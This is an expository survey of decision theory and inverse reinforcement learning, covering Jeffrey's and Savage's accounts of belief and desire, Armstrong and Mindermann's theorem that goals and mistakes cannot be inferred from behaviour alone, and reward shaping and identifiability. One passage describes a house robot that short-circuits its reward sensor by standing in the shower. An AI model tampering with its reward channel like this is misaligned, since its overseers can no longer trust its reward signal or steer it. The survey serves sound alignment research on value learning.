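Suppose Clara has applied for a job and thinks she is as likely to get it as not. Getting it has a desirability of 1 for her, and being rejected has a desirability of −1. With c at 0.5, the probabilities become 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the desirabilities become 1 ÷ 1.5 = 2/3 and −1 ÷ 0.5 = −2. The average desirability is still zero, since 0.75 × 2/3 − 0.25 × 2 = 0. Clara ranks all possible news in the same order on both accounts, even though the first says she considers the outcomes equally likely and the second makes her an optimist who would take a rejection very hard.

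Only c is still undecided, and the agent's strongest desires limit it. If nothing Clara can imagine is better than 1 or worse than −1, c can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and her probability of getting the job could be almost anything. If the limits are 10 and −10, c must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and her probability of getting the job between 0.45 and 0.55. If there were no limit in either direction, c would have to be zero and her probabilities would be unique.

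*Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (Wei Dai, 2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Vladimir Nesov's observation that two probability functions can represent an agent's preferences as well as one probability function and one utility function can. If the utilities are all positive and average 1, multiplying each outcome's probability by its utility gives numbers that also add up to 1. Clara's desirabilities can be rescaled to 1.5 and 0.5, and the products are then 0.75 and 0.25, the same numbers that served as her beliefs on the second account. One can mix the two functions until neither is clearly the belief. Mathematicians already knew of this representation. As Samet and Schmeidler (2019) note, Bolker's axioms guarantee that a ratio of two such measures can represent the agent's ranking.

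Dai worried that people treat beliefs and values very differently, because they think a belief can be mistaken but are much less sure that a value can. Dai's example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would work out what humanity wants by correcting people's false beliefs and mostly respecting their values. If the division between beliefs and values is arbitrary, the AI's choice of what to correct is arbitrary too. One commenter in the thread replied that the choice of representation is of little interest because it makes no difference to behaviour. Dai later tentatively suggested that humans divide their preferences as they do because evolution may have favoured people who had the same starting beliefs and differed mainly in their values. Such people can pass on a conclusion without all the evidence for it.

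### What could fix the division

One response is to keep Savage's convention and define an agent's probabilities as the ones we get by assuming that a prize has the same value in every state. This works as well as any other convention for predicting bets. Baccelli objects that it abandons the original aim, since Mrs Smith wanted to know what her husband believes. The convention can also lead to bad predictions. Karni cites work on insurance in which a company has described a client's choices correctly so far but attributes the wrong probabilities and utilities to him. When new information arrives, the company may offer a policy that he gladly accepts but that no longer gives him a reason to take the precautions the company is counting on.

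The insurance case suggests a better response, because the client can influence what happens. Drèze developed this idea from 1961 on. In his theory, an agent may strictly prefer to learn the result of a lottery before the state of the world becomes known, which he took as a sign that the agent thinks it can affect which state occurs. Karni's own theory explicitly includes the agent's actions and the information it may receive before choosing.

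In a medical case like Karni's, a man can exercise to lower his risk of a heart attack. Insurance that pays out after an attack makes having one less bad for him, and at some payment he would be equally well off either way. He would then have no reason to exercise for the sake of his heart, even after a worrying blood test, so an observer can recognise that policy from his choices. Suppose the observer finds two such policies. One pays nothing if he stays well and $50,000 if he falls ill, and the other pays $20,000 and $130,000. Then an extra $20,000 in health is worth as much to him as an extra $80,000 in illness. If he holds the first policy and is indifferent between these two additions to it, he must think that health and illness are equally likely. An observer who assumed that a dollar was worth the same to him in both would have inferred probabilities of 0.8 for health and 0.2 for illness.

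This kind of choice would also distinguish the two robots. Suppose the robot can see where the boxes are and can swap them before fetching one. On Account A it has no reason to swap them, because a red box is worth 10 on either shelf. On Account C it will move the red box to the right, where it is worth 40 rather than 2.5.

But Mr Smith cannot influence his wife's operation, and an economist who forecasts a recession can do little about it. Influence can also mislead an observer. Baccelli borrows Drèze's example of an archer who stands to win $100 if he misses a target. He can miss on purpose, so the observer learns little about his opinion of his aim from his eagerness to bet on a miss. In a later paper, *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (2019), Baccelli argues that bettors who can influence events can be compatible with Savage's framework, contrary to what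 most decision theorists suppose. An observer therefore cannot count on tampering to show up as a violation of Savage's postulates.

Where the agent has no influence over which state occurs, the observer needs evidence other than choices. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler determine both probability and utility without assuming how values in different states compare. They use changes in the agent's preferences when it receives information about how likely the states are. In the version that Baccelli describes, Mr Smith ranks lotteries over outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and "$100 and the operation has failed". The lotteries come with stated probabilities, so his rankings don't depend on how likely he thinks the operation is to succeed. If they show that an extra $100 after a failure matters to him as much as an extra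 $50 after a success, the observer can allow for that difference when inferring Smith's probabilities from his ordinary bets.

Mr Smith can say which of these he would prefer, but nobody can give him the choice. One could object that we might as well ask him how likely the operation is to succeed. Baccelli replies that the method still takes part of its data from his real bets, and so stays closer to the beliefs he acts on. But Baccelli thinks that any complete solution for an agent without influence must use preferences that no choice can reveal.

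### Can such theorems deliver radical interpretation?

Lewis and Davidson both admired Bolker's theorem and hoped it would help an interpreter work out a person's beliefs and desires from physical facts about her. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, argue that no existing theorem can do this. Their example is Karla, a female version of Lewis's Karl, and they assume that there is a truth about what she believes. They find that every theorem either leaves her beliefs open, requires more of her than any real person could satisfy, or needs information that is not among the physical facts.

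Jeffrey's theory leaves Karla's beliefs open, as the formulas show. This also affects what her words mean on Davidson's method. Suppose Karla gives two sentences probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 on one account, and 0.4 and 0.6 on another. If she holds a sentence true when its probability is above one half, she holds a different sentence true on each account. Davidson's interpreter then does not know which sentences to interpret charitably.

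Savage's theory requires too much of Karla. It requires acts that have the same consequence in every state, and a later version by Gaifman and Liu (2018) still requires two such acts. If Karla thinks a meteorite might soon wipe out humanity, she must have a preference about an act whose consequence is the same whether the meteorite does so or humanity survives for another 200,000 years.

Other theorists repair Jeffrey's theory by adding to the data. James Joyce adds facts about which propositions Karla is more confident in, but those facts are part of what the interpreter was trying to find out. Richard Bradley adds her preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". An interpreter can offer her chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but cannot set up a choice that shows which of the conditionals she would rather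 have true.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson overstate how much Jeffrey's theory leaves open. They hold that for almost any two logically independent propositions that Karla cares about and does not rule out, her preferences don't settle which she thinks more likely. One of their pairs is "it will snow in London and I will have a successful career" and "it will snow in Copenhagen and I will have a successful career". But if she cares only about her career, the two are equally desirable. The formula then multiplies both probabilities by the same number, 1 + cD, so whichever is more likely remains so. The order can change only when the desirabilities differ enough. For example, if a promotion has probability 0.4 and desirability 0.8, and a sunny weekend has probability 0.5 and desirability 0.1, setting c at 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.56 and 0.525, making the promotion more likely than the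 sunny weekend.

They also dismiss the idea that Karla's desires are unlimited, because it is psychologically doubtful and leads to well-known paradoxes. But the interpreter can learn a good deal even if her desires are limited. If the best and worst things she can imagine each matter a thousand times more to her than a sunny weekend, her preferences fix her probability for the sunny weekend to within about a tenth of one per cent of its value. The interpreter's large uncertainties are about her probabilities for the things that matter most to her.

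The best answer to their argument is that Lewis never meant decision theory alone to determine what Karla believes and wants. His principle of charity also requires her beliefs to be reasonable given her evidence. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that to apply this principle, the interpreter would already have to know what she believed before she got the evidence and how she understood it. This is a good objection if the interpreter applies the principles one after another. But Lewis wanted an account of Karla that satisfies them all together, and his interpreter knows everything that has ever reached her eyes and ears. No one has proved that only one account would satisfy them all, and a defender of Lewis would still have to say in physical terms what counts as her evidence.

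On Jeffrey's theory, the interpreter needs charity to fix Karla's probability for only one proposition, provided she is not neutral about it. That probability determines c, and with it all her other probabilities and desirabilities. When she has just made a mistake, the interpreter should choose a proposition that had no part in it. Savage's theory without the convention has a separate factor for every state, so the interpreter would have to rely on charity for nearly all of her beliefs.

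## The no-free-lunch theorem for agents that may be irrational

Savage and Jeffrey assumed that an agent makes no mistakes in getting from its beliefs and desires to its choices. But people plan too few steps ahead, give in to temptations they meant to resist and choose carelessly when they are tired, so anyone who wants to infer their goals from their choices must also know how they go wrong. In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that an observer cannot work out both the goals and the mistakes from behaviour alone, even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

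### Planners and compatible pairs

In their setting, a reward function R gives numbers between −1 and 1, and the agent's policy π picks a single action in each state. The planner p connects the two. It is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains everything about how the agent gets from its goal to its actions, including its foresight, its blunders and its biases. A planner and a reward function form a compatible pair if

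p(R) = π,

where π is the policy that the observer has seen. The observer already knows π and the environment perfectly, so further watching would add nothing.

Suppose the red-box robot's storeroom has a lamp. The lamp may be on or off and the red box may be on the left or the right, which makes four states. When the lamp is on, the robot fetches the red box. When it is off, the robot always goes to the right shelf. The operator wants red boxes, so the robot fails only when the lamp is off and the red box is on the left. At least five pairs are compatible with this policy:

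| Pair | Reward function | Planner | States in which the robot errs by its own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False map | 1 for a red box, 0 for a blue one | Goes where its map shows the most reward; in the dark, the map always shows red on the right | 1 of 4 |
| Greedy | 1 for the action the policy picks, 0 for the other | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 0 of 4 |
| Fixed | 0 for everything | Follows the policy whatever the reward function | 0 of 4 |
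| Reversed greedy | −1 for the action the policy picks, 0 for the other | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | 4 of 4 |
| Reversed false map | −1 for a red box, 0 for a blue one | Goes where the same map shows the least reward | 3 of 4 |

In this storeroom, the greedy pair's reward function describes a goal we can put in ordinary words, even though it looks like a trick because it merely copies the policy. The robot wants red boxes when the lamp is on, and wants to visit the right shelf when the lamp is off. Under this pair the robot has the wrong goal and makes no mistake, whereas under the false-map pair it has the right goal and a false belief.

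The fixed planner produces the same policy with any other reward function. A robot that wants only to burn the storeroom down will have that policy too if its planner ignores the wish. This is the entire proof of the first theorem, that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Behaviour can rule out combinations of planner and reward function, but never a reward function by itself.

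### What a wrong pair can cost

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI system that infers a person's reward function and then acts on it. They measure the damage it could do by regret, which is how much less reward the system's policy gets than the best policy would, judged by the person's true reward function.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had already proved a bound on regret for a related problem, in which an agent sees its rewards through a channel that may distort them. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. If the distortion can take any form, then for every world there is another that looks the same to the robot but in which each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r. The robot therefore cannot tell whether the shower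 reward is false and the reward for baking cakes is real, or the reverse.

The same argument works for an unknown planner, with −R in place of 1 − r. Suppose the best policy would earn a person 10 under reward function R, and the worst would earn −10. A policy that earns x under R earns −x under −R, and the best possible result under −R is also 10. The system's regret is therefore 10 − x if the person's true reward function is R and 10 + x if it is −R. These add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more, which is half of the largest possible regret. R and −R are both compatible with everything the person does, so no amount of observation helps the system avoid this.

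The bound applies only to the worst case. In the example, a system that does nothing and earns 0 has a regret of exactly 10 either way. The theorem assigns no probabilities to the reward functions, so it gives no reason to think that an ordinary guess about someone's goals will usually be that bad.

### Why more environments do not help

Observing a perfectly rational agent in more environments does help to identify its reward function. Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), distinguish two reasons why an observer may be unable to identify it. The first, which they regard as superficial, is that the zero and the unit of the rewards are arbitrary. The second is that the observer has not seen the agent in enough different environments. They give a method for an observer who can choose the environments. The number of environments it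 needs to find the rewards of d states to within ε grows only with the logarithm of d/ε. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments can be enough to identify the rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in them.

These results depend on knowing the planner. If the observer knows that the agent is optimal, each new environment rules out the reward functions under which the agent would have behaved differently. Without that knowledge, one can treat any collection of environments as a single larger one and construct the same kinds of planner-reward pairs for it. For example, if the operator installs a second lamp and the robot does something new in its light, one can add a clause to the greedy pair's reward function and a line to the fixed planner, and both pairs will fit as well as before.

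### Why simplicity does not help

Any set of observations fits countless theories, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring simple ones. Giving more weight to simple hypotheses also overcomes most no-free-lunch theorems. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong recalls that he at first hoped this would work for planners and rewards too.

His measure of simplicity was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. Suppose the simplest pair compatible with some policy takes a program of 10,000 bits. Running that pair's planner on its reward function gives the policy, so adding an instruction of, say, 50 bits gives a program for the policy. Another 100 bits turn this into a program for the greedy pair. Its reward function runs the policy and returns 1 if the action matches and 0 otherwise, and its planner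 searches for the action with the highest reward. The greedy pair therefore takes at most 10,150 bits, hardly more than the simplest pair. The fixed and the reversed greedy pairs are just as easy to build. The false-map pair and its reversal differ by only two minus signs, so a preference for simplicity cannot settle whether the robot likes red boxes or hates them.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, the version they presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later in 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that a sensible pair will be more complex than these degenerate ones. A sensible pair is one that matches our own judgement of what a person wants and where she goes wrong. It determines what she does, and also which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are, which is the kind of information in the last column of the table.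 On the greedy pair she never makes a mistake, and on the reversed greedy pair she makes the same mistake every time, so either record of her mistakes takes one line to write down. A sensible record would have to cover the actions of a whole life, counting leaving an umbrella on the train as a mistake but not dancing in the rain. If there is no short way to compute that record from the policy, the program for the sensible pair must contain a lot of extra information.

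Suppose the program for the sensible pair is 1,000 bits longer than the program for the greedy pair, and the observer halves a pair's initial probability for every extra bit. The odds then start at 2^1000 to 1 in favour of the greedy pair. Nothing the person does will change those odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

### What the constants hide

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. For any two languages, complexities differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations take little code, such as applying a planner to a reward function, searching for the best action or inserting a minus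 sign. They acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is an old open problem.

One of the paper's three reviewers pressed this point in a report published by NeurIPS (2018). In an early version of the theorem, the three degenerate pairs are among the 2^(L + 4C) simplest, where L is the length of the program for the policy and C is a constant that has to cover several kinds of overhead at once. If C is only 10 bits, the 4C multiplies the number of pairs that might be simpler by about a trillion. The reviewer wanted an upper limit on C. The reviewer also objected that the paper gave no reasons for assuming that the record of mistakes adds more than 5C bits to the policy, and that the 5 seemed chosen to make the proof work. The authors' reply on why the record should be complex persuaded the reviewer, who raised the paper's score but still thought that the regret bound added little to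 the one Everitt and colleagues had proved.

I trust the claim about sensible pairs less than the rest, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves describe what would undermine it.

Their argument fails if there is a simple way to get from the policy to the record of mistakes. There might be one, because if a brain contains something like wants and a way of pursuing them, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may work by simulating both. Producing the record of mistakes would then take almost no extra code. But the sensible pair would only be about as simple as the degenerate ones, so simplicity would not single it out or distinguish it from its own reversal.

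Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising long running times would count against the greedy pair, because its reward function has to run the policy once for every possible action. But it wouldn't rule out the fixed planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the fixed planner in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

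Two accounts of what a person wants can agree on everything she does and still lead an AI system to treat her very differently. In physics, this sort of ambiguity would be harmless. Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either theory and build the same satellite. The discussion beneath the post shows how the choice can matter for a person, using the example of someone who drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. On one account, drinking coffee is a lapse, and she would welcome help cutting down. On another, her mistake is avoiding heroin, because if she tried it she would behave like someone who wanted more.

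### False beliefs as a kind of planner

In this scheme, an agent's beliefs are part of its planner. If m is the agent's world model, p_m is the planner that returns the best policy for R in a world that works as m describes. When m is accurate, p_m is the fully rational planner. The false-map robot's planner is a p_m whose m is wrong about the dark.

The theorem allows every planner, including those that ignore the reward function, so it does not show that wrong goals and false beliefs are inseparable in an agent that we know plans perfectly with the model it has. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the reward depends on the state and the action. If the task ended after one step, a false belief about what an action leads to could not explain a bad choice, because the reward for that step would be the same whatever the agent believed.

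Where rewards depend on outcomes, as with the boxes, a similar argument does work for beliefs alone. For any policy, and any reward function that does not value all outcomes equally, the agent could believe that the action its policy picks always leads to the best outcome and that every other action leads to the worst. The policy is optimal given that belief. For example, the robot that wants to burn down the storeroom may be planning flawlessly if it believes that each trip it makes will start a fire.

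A robot that learns from what it sees should lose such a belief after a thousand trips without a fire. An observer can therefore dismiss the belief by assuming that the robot learns, but this is an assumption about the planner. The false-map and greedy pairs are harder to separate. If the observer adopts Savage's convention that a prize has the same value in every state, the robot wants the same thing whether the lamp is on or off. Its choices in the light then show that it wants red boxes, and its failure in the dark must come from a false belief or bad planning. If the observer instead assumes that the robot always knows where the boxes are and plans well, the failure must come from its goal.

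Accounts A, B and C of the robot's behavior leave out the possibility of bad planning. The robot may want the red box, know that it is on the left and still turn right because of a fault that appears only in the dark. A better map or a different goal would not fix that fault. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, therefore treats preferences, beliefs and biases as three things that nobody can separate by knowing the policy alone.

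### Looking inside the agent

The theorem concerns behaviour, so it leaves open whether an observer could do better by examining how the agent works. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player called Alice. She has a full house, kings over tens, and would lose only if her opponent, Bob, held the other two tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. Two explanations fit her call, and they give her opposite goals in this hand and opposite beliefs about who will win it. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, have judged from his manner that he has the tens, and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot.

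If Alice were a program, we could look at her code. A program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and calls when that chance is above one half, seems to be pursuing money. One that estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour, and calls when it is below one half, seems to be pursuing Bob. But this interpretation relies on the variable names. We would still have to establish that the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that chance, and a human brain has no such labels.

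Knowing an agent's full algorithm is not always enough to determine its goal. Armstrong's earlier post describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. This description is complete, yet it fits three interpretations. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the switch acts like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from a tiresome obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing.

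### Are the rival planners too strange to matter?

One can object that the theorem gets its result by admitting implausible planners, such as one that always does the worst thing for its own goal. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an earlier study in which Owain Evans and colleagues inferred simulated agents' tastes in restaurants, with decent results. The study allowed for just six planners, combining three kinds of agent (one merely erratic, two prone to temptation) with two states of knowledge (knowing the whole neighbourhood or being unsure which restaurants were open). None of the six worked against its own goal, so Armstrong and Mindermann find the success unsurprising. Even among those six, some of the conclusions took the form "either the agent is very erratic or it fails to foresee its temptations".

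One reader of Armstrong's post objected that he had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. The reversed reward functions imply that he would rather have stabbed himself, and he thought this was reason enough to discard them. Armstrong replied that it takes very little information to exclude any particular reward function, but that a great many others remain, often simpler than the right one. The reader answered that a few natural constraints might remove most of the dangerous ones, and the two did not agree. This example easily rules out the reversed pairs, but only if we already assume that people rarely act against their own goals, and it doesn't rule out the idea that a person intends every mistake he makes.

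A contributor to the LessWrong thread *reward learning summary* proposes a more systematic remedy, which is to score each planner by the average reward it would earn over many randomly chosen reward functions and treat high-scoring planners as more probable, since evolution tends to produce agents that can get what they want. Fixed and reversed planners score badly, but a planner with a false map also scores worse than one with a true map. An observer who used only this rule would therefore tend to mistake false beliefs for wrong goals, for example by favouring the explanation that the false-map robot knows where everything is and wants to visit the right shelf in the dark.

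### How people manage it

People constantly infer each other's goals, and are often right. In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Armstrong argues that they can do this because they make assumptions about one another, and evolution has given everyone much the same assumptions. He and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They are claims about a planner or a reward function that distinguish between planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy, so they cannot come from observing the policy.

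In their example, a spelling bee contestant has to spell "normative". She says "N, O, A", swears, calls herself an idiot and looks at her feet, blushing. Any onlooker concludes that she wanted to spell the word correctly and slipped. But the swearing and blushing are also behaviour, and could also mean that she wanted to misspell the word and then blush. The onlooker assumes that embarrassment is a sign of having missed a goal. With a few such assumptions, simplicity becomes useful again, because it is simpler to suppose that most displays of shame mean the same sort of thing.

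Armstrong's post applies this to a company that wants its software to detect clickbait, which he roughly defines as something people are likely to click on but would not ultimately want to see. The programmers choose the first examples, correct the software's errors and decide when it is good enough. They would do the same for pictures of dogs, but what counts as a dog is fairly objective. Whether a headline is clickbait depends on what its readers want, so at every step the programmers build in their own assumptions about what readers want. Armstrong thinks this is legitimate, and for now perhaps the only practical way. He expects trouble when the software has to classify new kinds of material, because human judgements about wants are a patchwork that may not extend well to them.

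In his 2020 post, Armstrong considers how much such help an algorithm would need. In the optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of preferences, beliefs and biases would be enough for the algorithm to understand everything people have written about psychology and learn the rest from it. In the pessimistic scenario, the three are too entangled in the brain for examples to separate them. He points to the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number affects someone's estimate of a price, and argues that it is formally very close to a taste preference. An algorithm without the right starting assumptions would treat a psychology paper as just more human behaviour to predict. Armstrong does not claim to know which scenario is true.

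### Later results

One of the NeurIPS reviewers objected that the paper contained no experiments with people and that existing methods perform well enough despite the ambiguity. Later work casts doubt on the second claim when the assumed planner is wrong. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof by Skalse and Abate that assuming an incorrect planner almost always yields an incorrect reward function. It also cites a result by Hong and colleagues that, in tasks with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the planner can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

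How much an observer can learn depends on which planner the agent has. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning its task. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero over time, the observer can learn which action the agent prefers in each state but, in general, nothing else about its preferences. The observer can learn more from an agent that follows the Boltzmann rule, under which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. How often such an agent takes each inferior action indicates how much worse that action is, so the observer can bound the error in the inferred rewards.

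For some planners, even an observer who knows exactly how they work cannot infer the whole reward function from their behaviour. Many people would choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30, which no constant discount factor can explain. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that the behaviour of agents who discount in such ways does not contain enough information about their rewards to identify the best policy for them.

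Schwarzer and colleagues take the theorem to leave two options, assuming a planner or learning about it from cases where the reward is already known. They choose the second and train a system on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. Nobody has to specify what kinds of mistakes the agents make, but the agents must behave the same way when the system is used as they did in the training examples. An agent that has just failed after a distribution shift may not meet that condition, since the shift may have changed the kinds of mistakes it makes.

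## Reward inference when the agent's model of the world is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers agents that may plan badly. An agent that plans well can still fail if its picture of the world is wrong, and an observer who knows that it plans well may not know what it believes. Rawat and Rust state the observer's problem by writing the policy as a function of three things:

π = f(β, r, p).

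Here β is the discount factor, r is the reward function and p is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to the outcomes of its actions. Anyone who has all three can calculate the policy. The identification problem is whether an observer can work backwards from the policy to a single β, r and p.

A count of the unknowns suggests that an observer can't infer both the agent's rewards and its model of the world from its policy alone. If an agent has two states and two actions, its policy consists of two numbers, the probability of taking the first action in each state. The policy depends on four rewards (one for each action in each state), four transition probabilities (the chance that each action in each state leads to the first state) and one discount factor. The observer would have to infer these nine unknowns from two numbers. Rawat and Rust count the parameters slightly differently and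 reach the same conclusion.

In the models they survey, an agent takes better actions more often, but not always. Economists attribute the variation to passing tastes that only the agent can observe, and machine-learning researchers to a bonus for varied behaviour. With rewards in suitable units, both arrive at

log [π(a | s) ÷ π(a′ | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′),

where Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted value of what the agent expects to follow. The policy therefore reveals how much better one action is than another in the agent's view, but not what either is worth.

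### A robot with two buttons

Suppose a robot moves between a storeroom, where it has work to do, and a yard, where it has none. Each place has a green button and a red one, and the robot presses one at every step. Pressing green puts it in the storeroom for the next step, and pressing red puts it in the yard. It presses green 88% of the time in both places. The natural logarithm of 0.88 ÷ 0.12 is about 2, so green is worth 2 more to the robot than red.

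Let d be the extra reward the robot gets from a step in the storeroom compared with a step in the yard, and c the extra cost to it of pressing red. Let m be the difference that pressing green instead of red makes, in the robot's opinion, to its chance of being in the storeroom next. Then

value of green − value of red = β × m × d + c.

Later steps drop out because the robot can choose again from either place. At least five accounts give a difference of 2:

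| What the robot wants | What it believes | β | Preferred button if it knows that someone has swapped the wires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for each step in the storeroom | Green leads to the storeroom, red to the yard | 0.5 | red |
| 8 for each step in the storeroom | The same, but each button does the opposite one time in four | 0.5 | red |
| 8 for each step in the storeroom | Green leads to the storeroom, red to the yard | 0.25 | red |
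| 4 for each step in the yard | Green leads to the yard, red to the storeroom | 0.5 | green |
| −2 for each press of the red button | Anything | any | green |

A robot that notices where it ends up will soon abandon the beliefs in the second and fourth rows. An observer who assumes the robot has learned what the buttons do can therefore discard those two accounts. In two of the remaining three, the robot wants to be in the storeroom, and in the third it dislikes a button.

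### Potential-based reward shaping

A general recipe turns the first account in the table into the last. Choose any number h(s) for each state, and replace the reward function r with

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s).

The agent now receives extra reward when it is about to enter a state and loses the same amount when it leaves. Over a whole course of action, these additions and subtractions cancel, leaving only −h(s) for the state where the agent started. Since that amount is the same for every action, the policy does not change. Andrew Ng and colleagues described this transformation, called potential-based reward shaping, in 1999.

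If h is 8 for the storeroom and 4 for the yard, the robot in the first row now earns 4 + 0.5 × 8 − 8 = 0 for pressing green in the storeroom and 4 + 0.5 × 4 − 8 = −2 for pressing red there. In the yard, it earns 0 + 0.5 × 8 − 4 = 0 for green and 0 + 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −2 for red. The storeroom no longer has any value in itself, and the robot loses 2 whenever it presses red.

The cancellation works only for the probabilities p used in the formula. As Rawat and Rust point out, the original and the shaped reward can lead to different behaviour under other dynamics. Suppose an electrician swaps the wires so that green leads to the yard, and the robot knows this. Red is then worth 2 more than green under the original reward, but green is still worth 2 more than red under the shaped reward.

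Suppose the robot keeps pressing green after the swap and spends its days in the yard. It may dislike the red button, or it may want to be in the storeroom and not know that the wires were swapped.

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) add in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that, for given dynamics, every reward function that produces the same policy is a shaped version of the true one. The simplest is the logarithm of the policy. For the robot, that is −0.13 for pressing green and −2.13 for pressing red, which is the last row of the table minus a constant. This reward always exists and only records what the agent tends to do.

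The inferred reward is still useful as long as the environment's dynamics stay the same. Van der Laan and colleagues show that it then gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. For example, starting from the yard, always pressing green is worth 4 more than always pressing red, whether the robot wants the storeroom or dislikes the red button. An engineer comparing policies for the present wiring therefore doesn't need to know which explanation is true.

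The distinction matters once the agent's circumstances change. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment with a simulated four-legged "ant" that learned to walk from demonstrations. One method learned a reward that depended on the dynamics of the ant's undamaged body, and the ant failed completely when the experimenters disabled two of its legs. Another method separated the reward from the shaping terms, and with that reward the ant developed a new crawling gait. This method's guarantee requires deterministic dynamics and a reward that depends only on the state. For the button robot, this would mean assuming that c is zero.

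### Assuming that the agent's beliefs are true

Economists use the term rational expectations for the assumption that an agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. Under this assumption, an observer can estimate p by watching the world. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes doing this by counting how often s′ followed when the agent chose action a in state s. If the robot has pressed green in the yard 500 times and arrived in the storeroom 500 times, the estimate is 1. This estimate measures the wiring, and it measures the robot's belief only if that belief is true, which is in doubt when the robot has just failed.

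A method can also assume, without saying so, that the agent's expectations are accurate. Some newer methods use the recorded transitions directly and never estimate the transition probabilities p. Rawat and Rust give the example of a study of people who read serial fiction and decide after each episode whether to continue. The researchers did not have to specify what readers expected from the next episode, but they used what actually came next in place of those expectations. A reader who stopped because of a mistaken expectation would therefore seem to have different tastes.

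Even when the agent's beliefs are true, its policy does not determine its goal. Cao and colleagues prove that, with β and p known, for any values an observer chooses for the total future reward the agent expects from each state, exactly one reward function fits both those values and the policy. This leaves as many undetermined quantities as there are states, so the robot has two. One is a constant added to every reward, which does not affect behaviour, and the other trades d against c.

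An observer can remove this freedom by restricting the reward, commonly by assuming a value for one action in every state. If the observer assumes that pressing red earns nothing in either place, they infer that the robot gains 2 from each press of green. If they assume instead that the reward depends only on the place, they infer that the robot gains 4 from each step in the storeroom. Both rewards fit the policy perfectly. Rawat and Rust call the assumption about a single action "far from innocuous", because a wrong value can fit just as well and still lead to wrong predictions about new conditions.

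The alternative is to watch the agent in more than one environment. It was Cao and colleagues who proved that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can be enough, and they showed that two different discount factors can be enough too. The button robot illustrates why. Under the old wiring m is 1 and under the new wiring it is −1, so the robot's preference for green is

βd + c under the old wiring, and −βd + c under the new.

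Half the sum of the two figures is c, and half the difference is βd. For a robot that wants the storeroom, the figures are 2 and −2, so c is 0 and, with β at 0.5, d is 4. For a robot that dislikes the red button, both figures are 2, so c is 2 and d is 0. Changing the robot's patience, β, would distinguish the two robots as well as changing the wiring does. With β at 0.75, the preference for green would rise to 3 in the robot that wants the storeroom and stay at 2 in the one that dislikes the red button.

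*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses shaping to state exactly what *sufficiently different* means. Two environments are too similar if one shaping of the reward in the first and another in the second can produce the same function. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into a test a computer can run. They stack the transition probabilities of both environments, with their discount factors, into a single matrix. The observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of the matrix, its number of independent rows, is one less than twice the number of states. The rank is 3 for the two wirings, as the test requires, but only 2 for two copies of the same wiring.

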